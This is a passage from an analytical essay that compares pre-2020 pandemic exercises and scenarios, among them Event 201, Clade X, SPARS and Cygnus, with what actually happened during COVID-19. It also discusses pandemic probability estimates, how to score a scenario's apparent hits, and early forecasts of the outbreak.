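The most likely explanation is that designers borrowed the severity of their virus's best-known relatives. The German planners made Modi-SARS almost identical to SARS, including its fatality of about 10 per cent, and changed only how early patients become infectious. Event 201's designers also started from SARS. HHS could rate its virus against several past influenza pandemics, including the mild one of 1968. But designers of coronavirus scenarios had only two frightening recent outbreaks and four other human coronaviruses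 that mostly cause colds. The severity of SARS-CoV-2 fell between these extremes, where no known human coronavirus had been.

With so few scenarios, this may reflect the habits of a small group of designers more than planning in general. Still, it complicates the criticism that planners rehearsed the wrong disease. An American official who relied on the numbers in Crimson Contagion would have expected too few deaths, but on roughly the right scale. One who relied on Event 201 or Modi-SARS would have expected the right family of virus, but a disease far deadlier than COVID-19.

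Severe scenarios err on the safe side for hospital beds, mortuaries and stocks of protective equipment, because a country with enough of these for a virus that kills 7 per cent of its victims can cope with one that kills less than 1 per cent. They are much less useful for preparing to find the virus, because a disease that puts half its victims in hospital is noticed quickly. Among ten people infected with Event 201's virus, the chance that none needs a hospital is about one in a thousand. Henrik Salje and colleagues estimated that about 3 per cent of people infected with SARS-CoV-2 in France in the spring of 2020 went to hospital. At that rate, the chance that none of ten infected people goes to hospital is roughly three in four.

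The real virus was therefore hard to control partly because most infections were mild. The German planners assumed that only about 7 per cent of infected people would have mild symptoms or none, so health officials could find most cases by looking for people who were plainly ill. With SARS-CoV-2, officials could find most infections only by testing large numbers of people who felt well or seemed to have a cold.

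## Which responses by governments and the public were foreseen

Journalists have twice reviewed how well the exercises' designers foresaw the way governments and the public would respond to a pandemic. Amy Maxmen and Jeff Tollefson published their review in Nature on 4 August 2020, and Scientific American reprinted it. Stern's review appeared in The Atlantic almost three years later.

Maxmen and Tollefson credit the exercises' designers with foreseeing much of the early disorder. In Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm, federal and state leaders fought over control while the epidemic kept doubling, hospitals could not take everyone who needed care, and vaccine stocks ran out. In Clade X, travel bans failed and officials contradicted one another. Besides the problems with tests and with leaders who rejected advice, Maxmen and Tollefson describe a broader gap in planning. Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center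 for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, told them that specialists had planned for the start of an outbreak, when a country can still contain it, and for the end, when there is a vaccine. He said they had neglected the "middle game" of testing, treating, tracing and isolating large numbers of people.

When Maxmen and Tollefson wrote, COVID-19 had killed about 650,000 people, no vaccine had completed a large trial, and none of the main variants had appeared. They praised Vietnam for its swift response, but a year later the Delta variant caused a severe wave there. Stern, who knew how these things had turned out, agrees about the early successes but adds that the designers underestimated how much mask rules would matter, how quickly vaccines would be developed, how strong the political backlash against both would be, how much the virus would evolve and how long the crisis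 would last.

*The SPARS Pandemic, 2025-2028* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2017) is a written scenario about communicating with the public. Neither review mentions it, but the table includes it, along with the German Modi-SARS study.

| Response | In the exercises and scenarios | In the real pandemic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hospitals | Dark Winter, Clade X, Cygnus | Italy and Spain rationed care in March 2020 | Foreseen |
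| Leaky travel bans | Clade X | Most bans only delayed the virus | Foreseen |
| Equipment shortages | Clade X, Crimson Contagion, Event 201 | Masks, gowns and gloves ran short | Foreseen |
| Quarrels between levels of government | Dark Winter, Atlantic Storm, Clade X | US states and the White House | Foreseen |
| Misinformation | Event 201, SPARS | Widespread from early 2020 | Foreseen |
| Vaccine refusal | SPARS | Widespread, and partisan in the US | Half foreseen |
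| Failure of testing | Sampling problems in Alice and Iris | Faulty US kits, then shortages | Missed |
| Leaders who reject their own advisers | None | United States, Brazil | Missed |
| Long national lockdowns | Local quarantines, closed schools | Many countries, often more than once | Missed |
| Fights over masks | Masks appear as scarce equipment | Bitter disputes over mask rules | Missed |
| Vaccine within a year | Only SPARS, at nine months | Under eleven months from the genetic sequence | Mostly missed |
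| Successive variants | Only Modi-SARS | Alpha, Delta, Omicron | Mostly missed |
| Length of the crisis | 18 months in Event 201, 34 in SPARS | WHO's emergency lasted 39 months | Underrated |
| Fast economic recovery | Years of turmoil in Event 201 | World output recovered in 2021 | Missed |

### Shortages and disputes

Most of the problems that exercise designers foresaw follow from simple arithmetic. For example, anyone who knows how many hospital beds a country has and how many patients an invented virus will send to them can predict a shortage. McCown, who ran influenza games at the US National Defense University, told Michigan Public that her players had worried about beds and ventilators and had discussed whether people could take time off work or had sick leave. She heard the same debates on television in 2020.

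The lesson from Clade X that travel bans let cases through was only partly right. Bans did not keep the virus out of the United States or most of Europe, but New Zealand and Taiwan combined strict border controls with other measures and kept infections very low for more than a year. A player who had learned that lesson might have dismissed a policy that worked well for some islands.

### Testing, leaders and life at home

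The failure of testing is the clearest example of something the exercises did not foresee. In a 25 March 2020 article collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Ed Yong of The Atlantic*, Alexandra Phelan, a health-law specialist at Georgetown University, could not recall any simulation that had considered it. Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who had taken part in the Crimson Contagion exercise, woke on 9 February 2020 to many emails reporting that the CDC's test kits did not work. The CDC had begun sending them out three days earlier.

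Even with working test kits, shortages would have limited testing. Yong lists swabs, masks for the staff taking samples, kits for extracting the virus's genetic material, the chemicals in those kits, and trained people. The United States bought the chemicals from three manufacturers so that it would have a reserve if one failed, but worldwide demand overwhelmed all three. Exercise designers had imagined a global scramble for masks and could have imagined one for tests. Participants in the British MERS exercises came closest to anticipating the problem when they asked about sampling outside hospitals.

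Think Global Health lists political leadership among the needs that American preparedness work had stressed for two decades. But experts had assumed that leaders would listen to them. According to Maxmen and Tollefson, no exercise explored what would happen if a White House sidelined its own public-health agency. The CDC stopped giving press briefings in March 2020, and in July four of its former directors wrote that the administration had silenced it. But in March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, told Yong that Trump had so far listened to the substance of all his recommendations.

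Designers also gave little thought to people staying at home for long periods. Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, argue that the strength and duration of the public's response surprised anyone who relied on experience with influenza. Antibody surveys suggest that well under 20 per cent of Americans had caught the virus by January 2021. The response was broadly similar in all fifty states despite differences in policy. Atkeson and Kissler take this as evidence that people were reacting to the level of disease as well as to orders.

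Even after the pandemic had begun, some experts underestimated how long social distancing would last. In March 2020 Fauci guessed, without much confidence, that it might take between four weeks and three months. But Stephen Kissler, then at Harvard, warned the journalist Ed Yong that several rounds of distancing might be necessary.

The exercises also had no rule that ordinary people must wear masks, and the political fights over masks depended on such a rule. The CDC advised healthy people against masks until April 2020 and then reversed its advice. Many American states and cities later required masks in public places, and whether a person wore one became a sign of party loyalty.

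### Variants, length and the economy

Exercise designers could hardly have predicted particular variants. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* assesses a project in which several teams had been projecting the pandemic's course months ahead since December 2020. Their scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unanticipated variant invalidated their assumptions. If teams with live data could make accurate projections only about five months ahead, it is unreasonable to expect a designer in 2018 to have imagined Omicron. But a designer could have included a mutation of some kind, as the German planners did for Modi-SARS.

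The missing variants help to explain why the designers misjudged how long the pandemic would last. In the Event 201 scenario, a vaccine or near-universal exposure would end the pandemic. By late 2022, an estimated 94 per cent of Americans had been infected and most had also been vaccinated, but the virus kept spreading because immunity faded and new variants could partly evade it.

Health ministries often neglected the later stages too. *Pandemic influenza preparedness and health systems challenges in Asia* reports that in 2008, preparations in Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam concentrated on finding and containing the first cases. Most of the six countries in the study had no plan for finding extra health workers in a pandemic.

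The designers were too pessimistic about the economy. Near the end of Event 201, a mock news report said that financial turmoil would last for years and perhaps a decade. The actual slump was short, and the official American recession lasted two months. The recovery depended heavily on government spending and vaccines, so a designer who expected no vaccine for a year or more had some reason to expect a long slump. The same report warned that the loss of trust in government and the media could last even longer, which may well prove right.

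### Why vaccines came sooner than planners expected

Before 2020, the fastest vaccine developed against a new target was probably the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. For SARS, American government scientists took 20 months to go from the virus's genetic sequence to the first human trial, and the outbreak had ended by then. Influenza vaccines were quicker to develop because manufacturers already updated them every year. Even so, most American doses for the 2009 pandemic arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

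Models reinforced the pessimism about vaccines. Atkeson and Kissler cite a prominent 2006 study in which Neil Ferguson and colleagues concluded that vaccination would have "almost no effect" on an influenza pandemic in the United States if it began more than 120 days after the first case worldwide, because they expected most of the harm to have happened by then. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 337 days after the first public report of COVID-19.

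The vaccine delay in the exercises was partly a plot device, and Clade X's organisers evidently thought that enough investment could cut it to months. But experts making sincere estimates in March 2020 were also too pessimistic. Seth Berkley, who ran Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, and others told Yong that a proven vaccine would take 12 to 18 months, and that making and delivering it would take even longer. At that point, no vaccine had been approved for any human coronavirus.

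Several of the leading COVID-19 vaccines used a method that American researchers had published in 2017. While studying MERS, they had found a way to hold the virus's spike protein, which it uses to enter cells, in the shape that produces the best antibodies.

Messenger RNA (mRNA) made the first steps faster. An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions from which the body makes a piece of the virus, so its designers need only the virus's genetic sequence. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health gave their candidate to the first volunteer 63 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But the technique was unproven in humans, and Berkley doubted that Moderna could easily make the vaccine on a large scale.

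Governments then took over much of the financial risk. Companies usually wait for good trial results before they build factories and make a vaccine in large quantities, because most candidates fail. In 2020 the American programme Operation Warp Speed and similar schemes elsewhere paid for development or promised to buy doses in advance. In July, for example, the United States agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech for nearly $2 billion if the vaccine won authorisation. Manufacturers could therefore begin production while trials were still running.

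Researchers also overlapped stages of testing that they would normally run one after another. Widespread infection shortened the trials too, because a trial can show that a vaccine works only after enough participants have caught the disease. Pfizer's trial, with more than 43,000 participants, recorded the 170 cases it needed for its final analysis in under four months.

Kendall Hoyt, a member of a group that had hoped to prepare the way for a national COVID commission, called Warp Speed "a stunning success" in Fortune (2023), but argued that the United States still needed a lasting system for delivering medicines in a crisis. The success also involved some luck, since nobody could be sure in January 2020 that the new virus would be an easier target than HIV, for which scientists still have no vaccine after four decades of research.

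Planners' mistakes about vaccines and behaviour were closely connected. The table gives American deaths from February 2020 to February 2024 in Atkeson and Kissler's model.

| Case | Deaths in the model |
|---|---|
| Actual behaviour and vaccines | 1,180,000 |
| Actual behaviour, no vaccines | 1,979,000 |
| Vaccines from late December 2020, no change in behaviour | 3,345,000 |

The difference between the first two rows is just under 800,000 lives. Without the earlier change in behaviour, most people would have caught the virus before they could get a vaccine, but about 68 per cent of Americans were vaccinated before their first infection. As a check, the researchers assumed that those people would have been four times as likely to die of that infection without the vaccine, and estimated that 845,000 lives were saved.

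They do not treat the last row as realistic, since more than 60,000 people a day die in it at the peak, and people would surely have kept apart without being told to. But the row shows why the 2006 conclusion looked sensible to anyone who assumed the public would change its habits only briefly.

### The SPARS scenario

SPARS is the strongest evidence that planners did not overlook the public. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2017 for people who explain health risks to the public. It is a story in 19 chapters, most of which end with a communication problem and questions for discussion. Groups can run it as a tabletop exercise.

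For *The SPARS Pandemic 2025–2028*, Brunson, Chandler and colleagues (2020) first chose the period, then defined four possible worlds using two critical uncertainties: how much access people would have to information technology and how divided society would be. They set the scenario in the world with nearly universal access and deep divisions, which they called the "echo chamber". They based its disputes partly on past controversies over drugs and vaccines, and said that they did not intend to predict events.

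In the story, a new coronavirus kills three members of a church congregation in St Paul, Minnesota, after some of the group return from the Philippines. The estimated case fatality rate starts at 4.7 per cent but later falls to 1.1 and then 0.6 per cent, and many people conclude that officials exaggerated the danger. The antiviral drug Kalocivir receives emergency authorisation. A video of a three-year-old vomiting after a dose spreads much faster than the government's reply, and a large trial then finds that the drug does little good.

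In the scenario, a vaccine called Corovax arrives in July 2026, nine months after the first deaths. Opponents say that the company rushed the tests, that the long-term effects are unknown and that natural infection gives better protection. By mid-August, 68 per cent of Americans have seen a message against the vaccine. Separate groups of opponents, including alternative-medicine supporters, Muslims who believe the vaccine is unclean and African Americans who fear government experiments, unite online. Others claim that drug companies created the virus or that it escaped from a secret weapons laboratory.

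Much of this closely resembles what happened with COVID-19. The American authorities authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation in June, after trials had found no benefit. Opponents of the COVID-19 vaccines used most of the arguments in the story. In SPARS, Japan refuses to approve Corovax and waits for a vaccine of its own. In reality, Japan asked for domestic trials and approved its first COVID-19 vaccine in February 2021, two months after the United States.

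The imagined disease was also unusually realistic. Other designers made their coronaviruses about as severe as SARS, but Schoch-Spana and colleagues chose a final fatality rate within the range of estimates for COVID-19. In their scenario, people could also spread the virus for days before they felt ill. Their largest medical error was to make SPARS much more dangerous to children than to adults. Children are therefore among the first to receive the vaccine in the scenario, and worried parents lead the campaign for it. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and many parents saw little reason to vaccinate their children.

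SPARS also got the politics of vaccination backwards, although it anticipated that politicians might choose a position to oppose the other party. In the scenario, Republicans have high vaccination rates, and many Republicans in Congress begin to support the antiviral Kalocivir after a former Democratic president hesitates to recommend it. By late 2021, about nine in ten Democrats had received a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with about six in ten Republicans, according to polls by KFF, a health research organisation.

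The SPARS Pandemic also overestimates how well persuasion would work. In its scenario, opposition to Corovax falls by 23 per cent after targeted advertising and a prominent activist's change of heart. Technology companies cooperate with the government, with little argument about it. In the real pandemic, similar contacts between officials and social media companies led to a lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court. The scenario also has no lockdowns, mask mandates or variants.

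A story with so many incidents was bound to get some of them right, so the individual matches are weak evidence of foresight. The choice of subject is stronger evidence, because in 2017 the writers thought a new vaccine might meet organised resistance and that officials should practise for it. Some readers later mistook the document for proof of a plot. According to Science Feedback, an Instagram video in January 2024 presented it as a plan for a real pandemic.

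### Why some responses were harder to foresee

Exercise designers were good at foreseeing problems that followed from the size of the outbreak and the shortage of supplies, but worse at foreseeing those that depended on what leaders and citizens would choose to do. Virologists can compare a new pathogen with its relatives, but designers have no similar guide to how a particular president or city will react. Atkeson and Kissler consider predicting behaviour in epidemics an unsolved problem. New York City reacted late despite several weeks' warning from the outbreak in Italy, yet deaths in New York seem to have changed behaviour across the rest of the country.

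The choice of players made the problem worse. In Clade X, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration played the health secretary and a former deputy attorney general played the attorney general. People with such careers are likely to take scientific advice seriously, and nobody played a leader who denied there was a problem. Inglesby told Stern that too many exercises protect participants from feeling demoralised, but Jennifer Nuzzo of Brown University warned that overwhelmed participants stop engaging.

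Politics was also awkward for the organisers to portray. The president was absent from Clade X and so could not contradict the players in public. HHS would have found it even harder to write a Crimson Contagion script in which the sitting president undermined the department. SPARS avoided this difficulty by using invented politicians and a story set eight years in the future.

Clade X had these omissions because it was for national security officials, and its designers chose problems that those officials could debate in a day. Five of the seven people on the SPARS project team also worked on Clade X, which took place seven months later, so they already knew how a vaccine might divide the public.

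Event 201 and Clade X both end before the public has a vaccine, so they show little of how the public might react to one. In SPARS, about three-quarters of the pandemic takes place after the vaccine arrives. Similarly, about three-quarters of the COVID-19 emergency declared by WHO came after Britain authorised a vaccine, and that period included the Delta and Omicron waves and most of the conflict over vaccination.

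## Whether anyone had the probability of a pandemic right

Most of the exercises can't be judged on calibration, because their organisers never said how likely the imagined outbreak was. The Event 201 organisers said a pandemic was "only a matter of time", which would have been just as true if the next one had come in 2090. The 90 per cent chance in Crimson Contagion's script referred only to how severe an outbreak already under way would become.

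Some people did publish figures before 2020. They were mostly government risk analysts, insurance modellers and economists, and they disagreed a lot.

### Estimates from before 2020

Germany's federal government sorts emergencies into five classes of likelihood. It put Modi-SARS, the imagined pandemic in its 2012 study, in the middle one, for events that happen once in 100 to 1,000 years, or a chance of 0.1 to 1 per cent a year. The estimate only makes sense as the chance of any outbreak of roughly that size, since the chance of the exact story, with its trade fair and returning student, is close to zero. The planners also warned that such figures do not predict how far apart events will be. The Rhine at Cologne, for example, had a "flood of the century" in 1993 and another in 1995.

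Insurers price hurricane and earthquake cover with catastrophe models, which simulate far more disasters than history has recorded. Nita Madhav and colleagues applied the method to influenza in a 2017 chapter of *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on health spending. They put the annual chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as the mild one of 2009 at about 3 per cent, and the chance of one that kills nearly 6 million people or more at 1 per cent. They put the annual chance of a pandemic that kills as large a share of humanity as the one in 1918 below 0.02 per cent. They estimated that influenza pandemics would kill a little over 230,000 people a year on average.

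In *Pandemic risk* (2018), Fan, Jamison and Summers estimated about 720,000 deaths a year, three times as many. They started with the historical record, in which six influenza pandemics since the 1700s each killed 0.03 to 0.08 per cent of the world's population and the 1918 pandemic killed at least 1.1 per cent. For the most severe events, they also used modelled data. They cite an insurance-industry estimate that an outbreak on the scale of 1918 has a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, at least 25 times Madhav's figure.

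Part of that gap comes from how "another 1918" is defined. A pandemic that killed the same share of humanity as the 1918 one would now cause more than 80 million deaths. But according to another estimate that Fan and colleagues cite, a 1918-type pandemic would have killed only 21 to 33 million people in 2015. Two modellers who agree about the virus could therefore give very different odds.

Fan and colleagues also estimated the cost of the risk at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of global income. Lost income makes up about $80 billion of this. The rest is the value of the lives lost, which economists infer from how much money people want for accepting a slightly higher risk of death. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security introduced Event 201 with a similar figure, an average loss of $570 billion a year.

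However, no one could have used the average loss alone to work out how likely a pandemic was in 2020. A disaster that costs $57 trillion once a century and one that costs $5.7 trillion once a decade both average $570 billion a year.

Better probability estimates would not have corrected the planners' choice of disease either. Madhav and colleagues called influenza the most likely cause of a severe pandemic. Fan and colleagues concluded that preparations should focus on influenza and on a severe scenario, and British planners had done both.

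### Reading COVID-19 off an exceedance curve

Madhav and Fan both present the risk as an exceedance curve. For every possible death toll, the curve gives the chance that a pandemic at least that deadly will begin in a given year. If r(s) is the yearly chance of a pandemic of severity s or worse, then 1/r(s) is the return period, the average number of years between such events. The curve falls as s grows, because a pandemic that kills 50 million people has also killed 10 million. The area under it is the expected severity per year:

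E(s) = ∫ r(s) ds

To draw the curve, modellers choose plausible ranges for where a new virus might jump from animals to people, how easily it spreads and how often it kills. They pick values from those ranges, simulate the outbreak day by day as people travel, and repeat this millions of times. Then they rank the simulated pandemics by deaths.

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues did this again after COVID-19 in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, adding new coronaviruses to influenza. Their catalogue contains 100,000 simulations of the next year. In about 1,000 of them, a pandemic starts and kills at least 68 million people, so they put the yearly chance of a pandemic that deadly at 1 per cent.

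| Yearly chance of at least this toll | Influenza only (2017) | Influenza and new coronaviruses (after COVID-19) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | – | 5.6 million |
| about 3% | 150,000 to 600,000 (the 2009 death rate) | 22 million |
| 1% | nearly 6 million | 68 million |
| 0.1% | – | 220 million |
| under 0.02% | over 80 million (the 1918 death rate) | – |

COVID-19's place on these curves depends on the death count used. The reported toll of just over 7 million is near the 1 per cent point on the 2017 curve, so a pandemic that deadly should occur about once a century. WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths falls between that curve's last two points, and a straight line between them on logarithmic axes gives roughly 0.15 per cent a year, or once in 650 years. On the newer curve, a pandemic should reach the WHO estimate about once in 35 years and the reported toll slightly less often than once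 in 20 years.

The newer chapter's best-known claim is that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of occurring each year and is therefore not a "once in a century" event. Madhav and colleagues apply this range to the 6.5 million deaths countries had reported by the end of 2022. But their tables give a yearly chance of 4.5 per cent for 8 million deaths, and 2 to 3 per cent only for about 20 to 35 million. The range therefore fits COVID-19's excess deaths much better than its reported deaths. Over five years, the chance is 10 to 14 per cent, within the British government's current band of 5 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic pandemic.

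The reason the two curves differ so much is less clear. At a yearly chance of 1 per cent, the estimated toll rose from 6 million to 68 million. Adding coronaviruses explains only some of this, because expected deaths from influenza alone rose from 230,000 to 1.6 million a year. Madhav and colleagues say they used new data, corrected for unreported deaths and adjusted for population change. Experiencing COVID-19 may also have influenced their choices. A careful reader of the best model available in 2019 would have thought a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 considerably less likely than a careful reader does now.

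Both averages also depend heavily on disasters that nobody has seen. In the newer catalogue, 1.4 per cent of the simulated outbreaks kill more than 50 million people each, and these account for 68 per cent of all deaths. The published margins of error cover only chance variation in sampling from the catalogue, not the possibility that the model is wrong about, say, how governments would behave if hundreds of millions of people were dying. The modellers say drastic quarantines might keep the toll below their estimates, or the collapse of society might push it far above them.

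The German planners analysed only one scenario, which gave them a single rough point on such a curve. They recommended that future studies cover several outbreaks of differing likelihood and severity.

### What eight years without a Modi-SARS can show

The German estimate is a probability, so in principle events can count for or against it. If the true rate of pandemics as lethal as Modi-SARS was 1 per cent a year, the top of the government's range, the chance of at least one in the eight years from 2013 to 2020 was 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 per cent. At the bottom of the range, 0.1 per cent a year, it was 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8 per cent.

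No such pandemic occurred, since COVID-19 was far less lethal. The probability of eight years without one was 0.923 at the higher rate and 0.992 at the lower, a ratio of only about 1.08 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 2012 should therefore have given the lower one a probability of 52 per cent at the end of 2020. Reaching a ratio of 10 to 1 would take about 250 years without such a pandemic.

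If a pandemic that lethal had occurred, it would have favoured the higher rate by almost 10 to 1 (7.7 divided by 0.8). A single very rare disaster is considerable evidence about how often such disasters happen, while a few years without one are almost no evidence.

COVID-19 provides some evidence about the probability of pandemics of its own size, but which estimate it favours depends on where one starts counting. One modeller might put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 1 per cent a year, and another at 3 per cent. There was one such pandemic in the ten years to 2020, which favours the second modeller by about 2.5 to 1. But there was also only one in the hundred years to 2020, which favours the first by about 2.5 to 1. *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19.

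The shorter period is the better guide if the risk has been rising, as Madhav and colleagues believe. Otherwise the longer period is better, because it contains more evidence. Neither establishes the probability of a pandemic several times worse than COVID-19.

### How to score a scenario's hits

Without a probability to check, people tend to judge a scenario by how closely it resembles later events. This can mislead badly, as it did with an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held with the Munich Security Conference in March 2021. In the scenario, monkeypox breaks out in the fictional country of Brinia and spreads around the world. According to HKBU Fact Check (2022), a service at Hong Kong Baptist University, the scenario has terrorists releasing the virus on 15 May 2022. Health authorities in several countries began to find real monkeypox cases that same month.

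Many people on Facebook took this as proof that someone had planned the outbreak. NTI called the match "purely a coincidence", and there are good reasons to believe it.

One reason an exercise can resemble a later outbreak, as with Event 201, is that many exercises are held. Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn’t mean outbreak was planned* (2022) makes this point again. Suppose, for illustration, that there had been fifty exercises, each with a 2 per cent chance of matching some later outbreak in a way that would startle people. The chance of at least one such match would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. Hardly anyone shares posts about the scenarios that did not come true, such as the enterovirus outbreak that Catastrophic Contagion set in 2025 or the H7N9 pandemic in Crimson Contagion.

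NTI's scenario matched the real outbreak in the name of the virus and the month, but not in origin, severity or scale. Its virus was an engineered strain that caused more than 3 billion cases and 270 million deaths in 18 months, a fatality rate of about 9 per cent. The real outbreak involved a natural strain that had historically killed at most 1 per cent of patients. By the end of 2023, the outbreak had caused somewhat over 90,000 confirmed cases and fewer than 200 deaths.

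Even the choice of monkeypox was a less remarkable guess than it seems, because any specialist listing candidate viruses in 2021 might well have included it. Nigeria had been dealing with an outbreak since 2017, and Britain and the United States both found cases in 2021. NTI picked monkeypox from options its advisers offered, partly because it differed from the virus that causes COVID-19.

A fair score therefore needs a comparison with what an ordinary person would have guessed. One simple way is to divide 1 by the probability that a sensible layman would have given the detail in advance. Almost anyone would expect hospitals to fill up in a severe pandemic. If the layman's figure is 95 per cent, a designer who includes full hospitals scores 1.05, barely more than the 1 for a detail that was certain. A vaccine within a year of the outbreak seemed much less likely in 2017. If the layman would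 have given it 5 per cent, the SPARS scenario scores 20 for including it.

But the same rule has to apply to the mistakes. SPARS also had Republicans vaccinating more readily than Democrats, and since it attached no probability to any detail, there is no way to tell how many points to take away for that. Both details may have been thought unlikely and included because they made for useful discussion.

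Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether anyone had the probability right. In a 1975 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, students estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When later asked to recall their estimates, most remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to outcomes they now believed had happened. People looking back at pandemic warnings can make the same error. Jensen, the editor of a medical newsletter, retold Madhav's 2017 chapter under a title to the effect that COVID-19 was predicted and ignored. The chapter's estimate was a 1 per cent chance each year of an influenza pandemic with nearly 6 million deaths, which meant that such a pandemic would almost certainly not occur in any given year.

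The best protection against choosing details in hindsight is to list every checkable statement in a scenario before comparing any with events, and then score the whole list. The journalists who reviewed the pandemic exercises mostly started with what had happened in 2020 and worked back to the scripts. That is a reasonable way to find what planners overlooked, but it measures their foresight poorly because the reviewer has already decided which details matter.

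### Forecasts in the first months of 2020

After the new virus appeared, some people did make forecasts that anyone could score. The best-known were the "superforecasters". Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes them as the most accurate 1 to 2 per cent of participants in tournaments that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015. Open Philanthropy, which had helped pay for Clade X and Event 201, hired their company, Good Judgment, to publish and track forecasts of the pandemic.

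In one early forecast, the superforecasters badly underestimated the spread of COVID-19. On 20 February 2020 they gave only a 3 per cent chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases a month later, as the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that April in the essay *A Failure, but Not of Prediction*. WHO counted about 234,000 on 20 March. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.03)², or 0.94, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

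The superforecasters' mistake is fairly easy to explain. By 20 February WHO had counted about 76,000 cases, all but about 1,100 of them in China, where the epidemic was slowing. A forecaster who followed the total would have expected it to level off, but cases outside China were doubling about every four days and passed 150,000 within a month. One miss does not prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, but this was the most important thing to get right that month.

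Forecasters on Good Judgment Open, the company's public website, look more accurate. On a question that closed on 29 February 2020 and was settled with CDC figures, 358 forecasters put 95 per cent on the correct one of five ranges. But that was their final forecast, made when the answer was almost clear. A useful test would score their forecasts from weeks earlier.

Specialists also struggled to predict the spread. In February 2020 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, expected 40 to 70 per cent of people worldwide to catch the virus within about a year. He lowered the range within weeks. According to a later estimate in *The Lancet*, the share reached 44 per cent only in November 2021, so his first estimate was roughly right about the extent but too early.

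*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 outbreak* surveyed specialists in modelling infectious disease 13 times between February and May 2020. It averaged their probabilities with equal weight and compared the results with those of an imaginary forecaster with no skill. The average was more consistently accurate than any single expert, although some individual usually did better on a given question. Nobody could have known in advance which one, so a government that wanted odds at the time would have done best to ask many experts and average their answers.

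Alexander thought the larger mistake was how people responded to uncertain forecasts. Officials and journalists had reassured the public because there was no proof that a pandemic was coming, when even a modest chance of one was reason enough to prepare.

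## Whether rehearsal improved the response

An exercise that predicts nothing may still be worth holding if it improves the response. The best evidence that it does would come from an experiment. A health ministry could have a randomly chosen half of its hospitals rehearse an outbreak, then compare how quickly the two halves isolated patients in a real one, but nobody can run such an experiment on whole countries.

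Comparing countries that had held exercises with those that had not is a poor way to test whether rehearsal helped. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* (Thornton, Iannotti and colleagues, 2021) reports that 42 of 104 countries in a 2018 WHO survey had tested their influenza plans in an exercise during the previous five years. Countries that held exercises may also have been richer, or may have rehearsed because they had just suffered an epidemic, and either could affect how many people died.

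The remaining way to judge whether an exercise helped is to trace individual changes. This requires showing that the exercise exposed a gap, that somebody closed the gap as a result, that responders then used the improvement, and that they would not have had it anyway. The last condition is usually the hardest to show. British officials often failed to close the gaps that exercises exposed.

### What became of the Cygnus lessons

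On 9 June 2020 James Bethell, a health minister, told the House of Lords that the government had accepted all the recommendations of Exercise Cygnus and that many had "proved invaluable" against COVID-19 (Hansard, 2020). However, in an internal analysis from the same month, officials counted eight of the 22 lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. The table shows the main unfinished work.

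| Subject | State in June 2020 | Reason, or what remained |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating with the public (three lessons) | Paused | Key staff had moved to the COVID-19 response |
| Extra capacity in social care (two lessons) | Policy paper finished, guidance paused | Staff had moved to Brexit planning |
| Antiviral drugs (two lessons) | In progress | Final strategy depended on the strain; collection points not settled |
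| Excess deaths | In progress | Framework still in draft; some areas well short of the capacity they needed |
| School closures | Partly done | Legal power drafted; study of the effects on society unfinished |
| National strategy and guidance | Paused | Waiting for all the other work |

The usual explanation is Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. According to Reed's BBC article *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, officials slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 pieces of the health department's pandemic work for Yellowhammer, including preparations in care homes. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which ministers had set up to act on Cygnus, did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

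But the work was already in trouble by August 2017, when Katharine Hammond warned that the health department had not committed enough staff. The board was meant to finish by early 2018, and Hallett concludes in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) that it would have missed that deadline with or without Yellowhammer. The order of the work made delays worse, because officials could not update the national strategy until every other part was complete, and Wales appears to have waited for the strategy before acting. Scotland did somewhat better, but eight of the 22 recommendations were unfinished when the pandemic arrived, including one on checking that masks fitted.

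Yellowhammer also had benefits. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the inquiry that it had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic, partly because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff. In their June 2020 analysis, officials credited it with making it easier to move staff between departments and collect information from local services.

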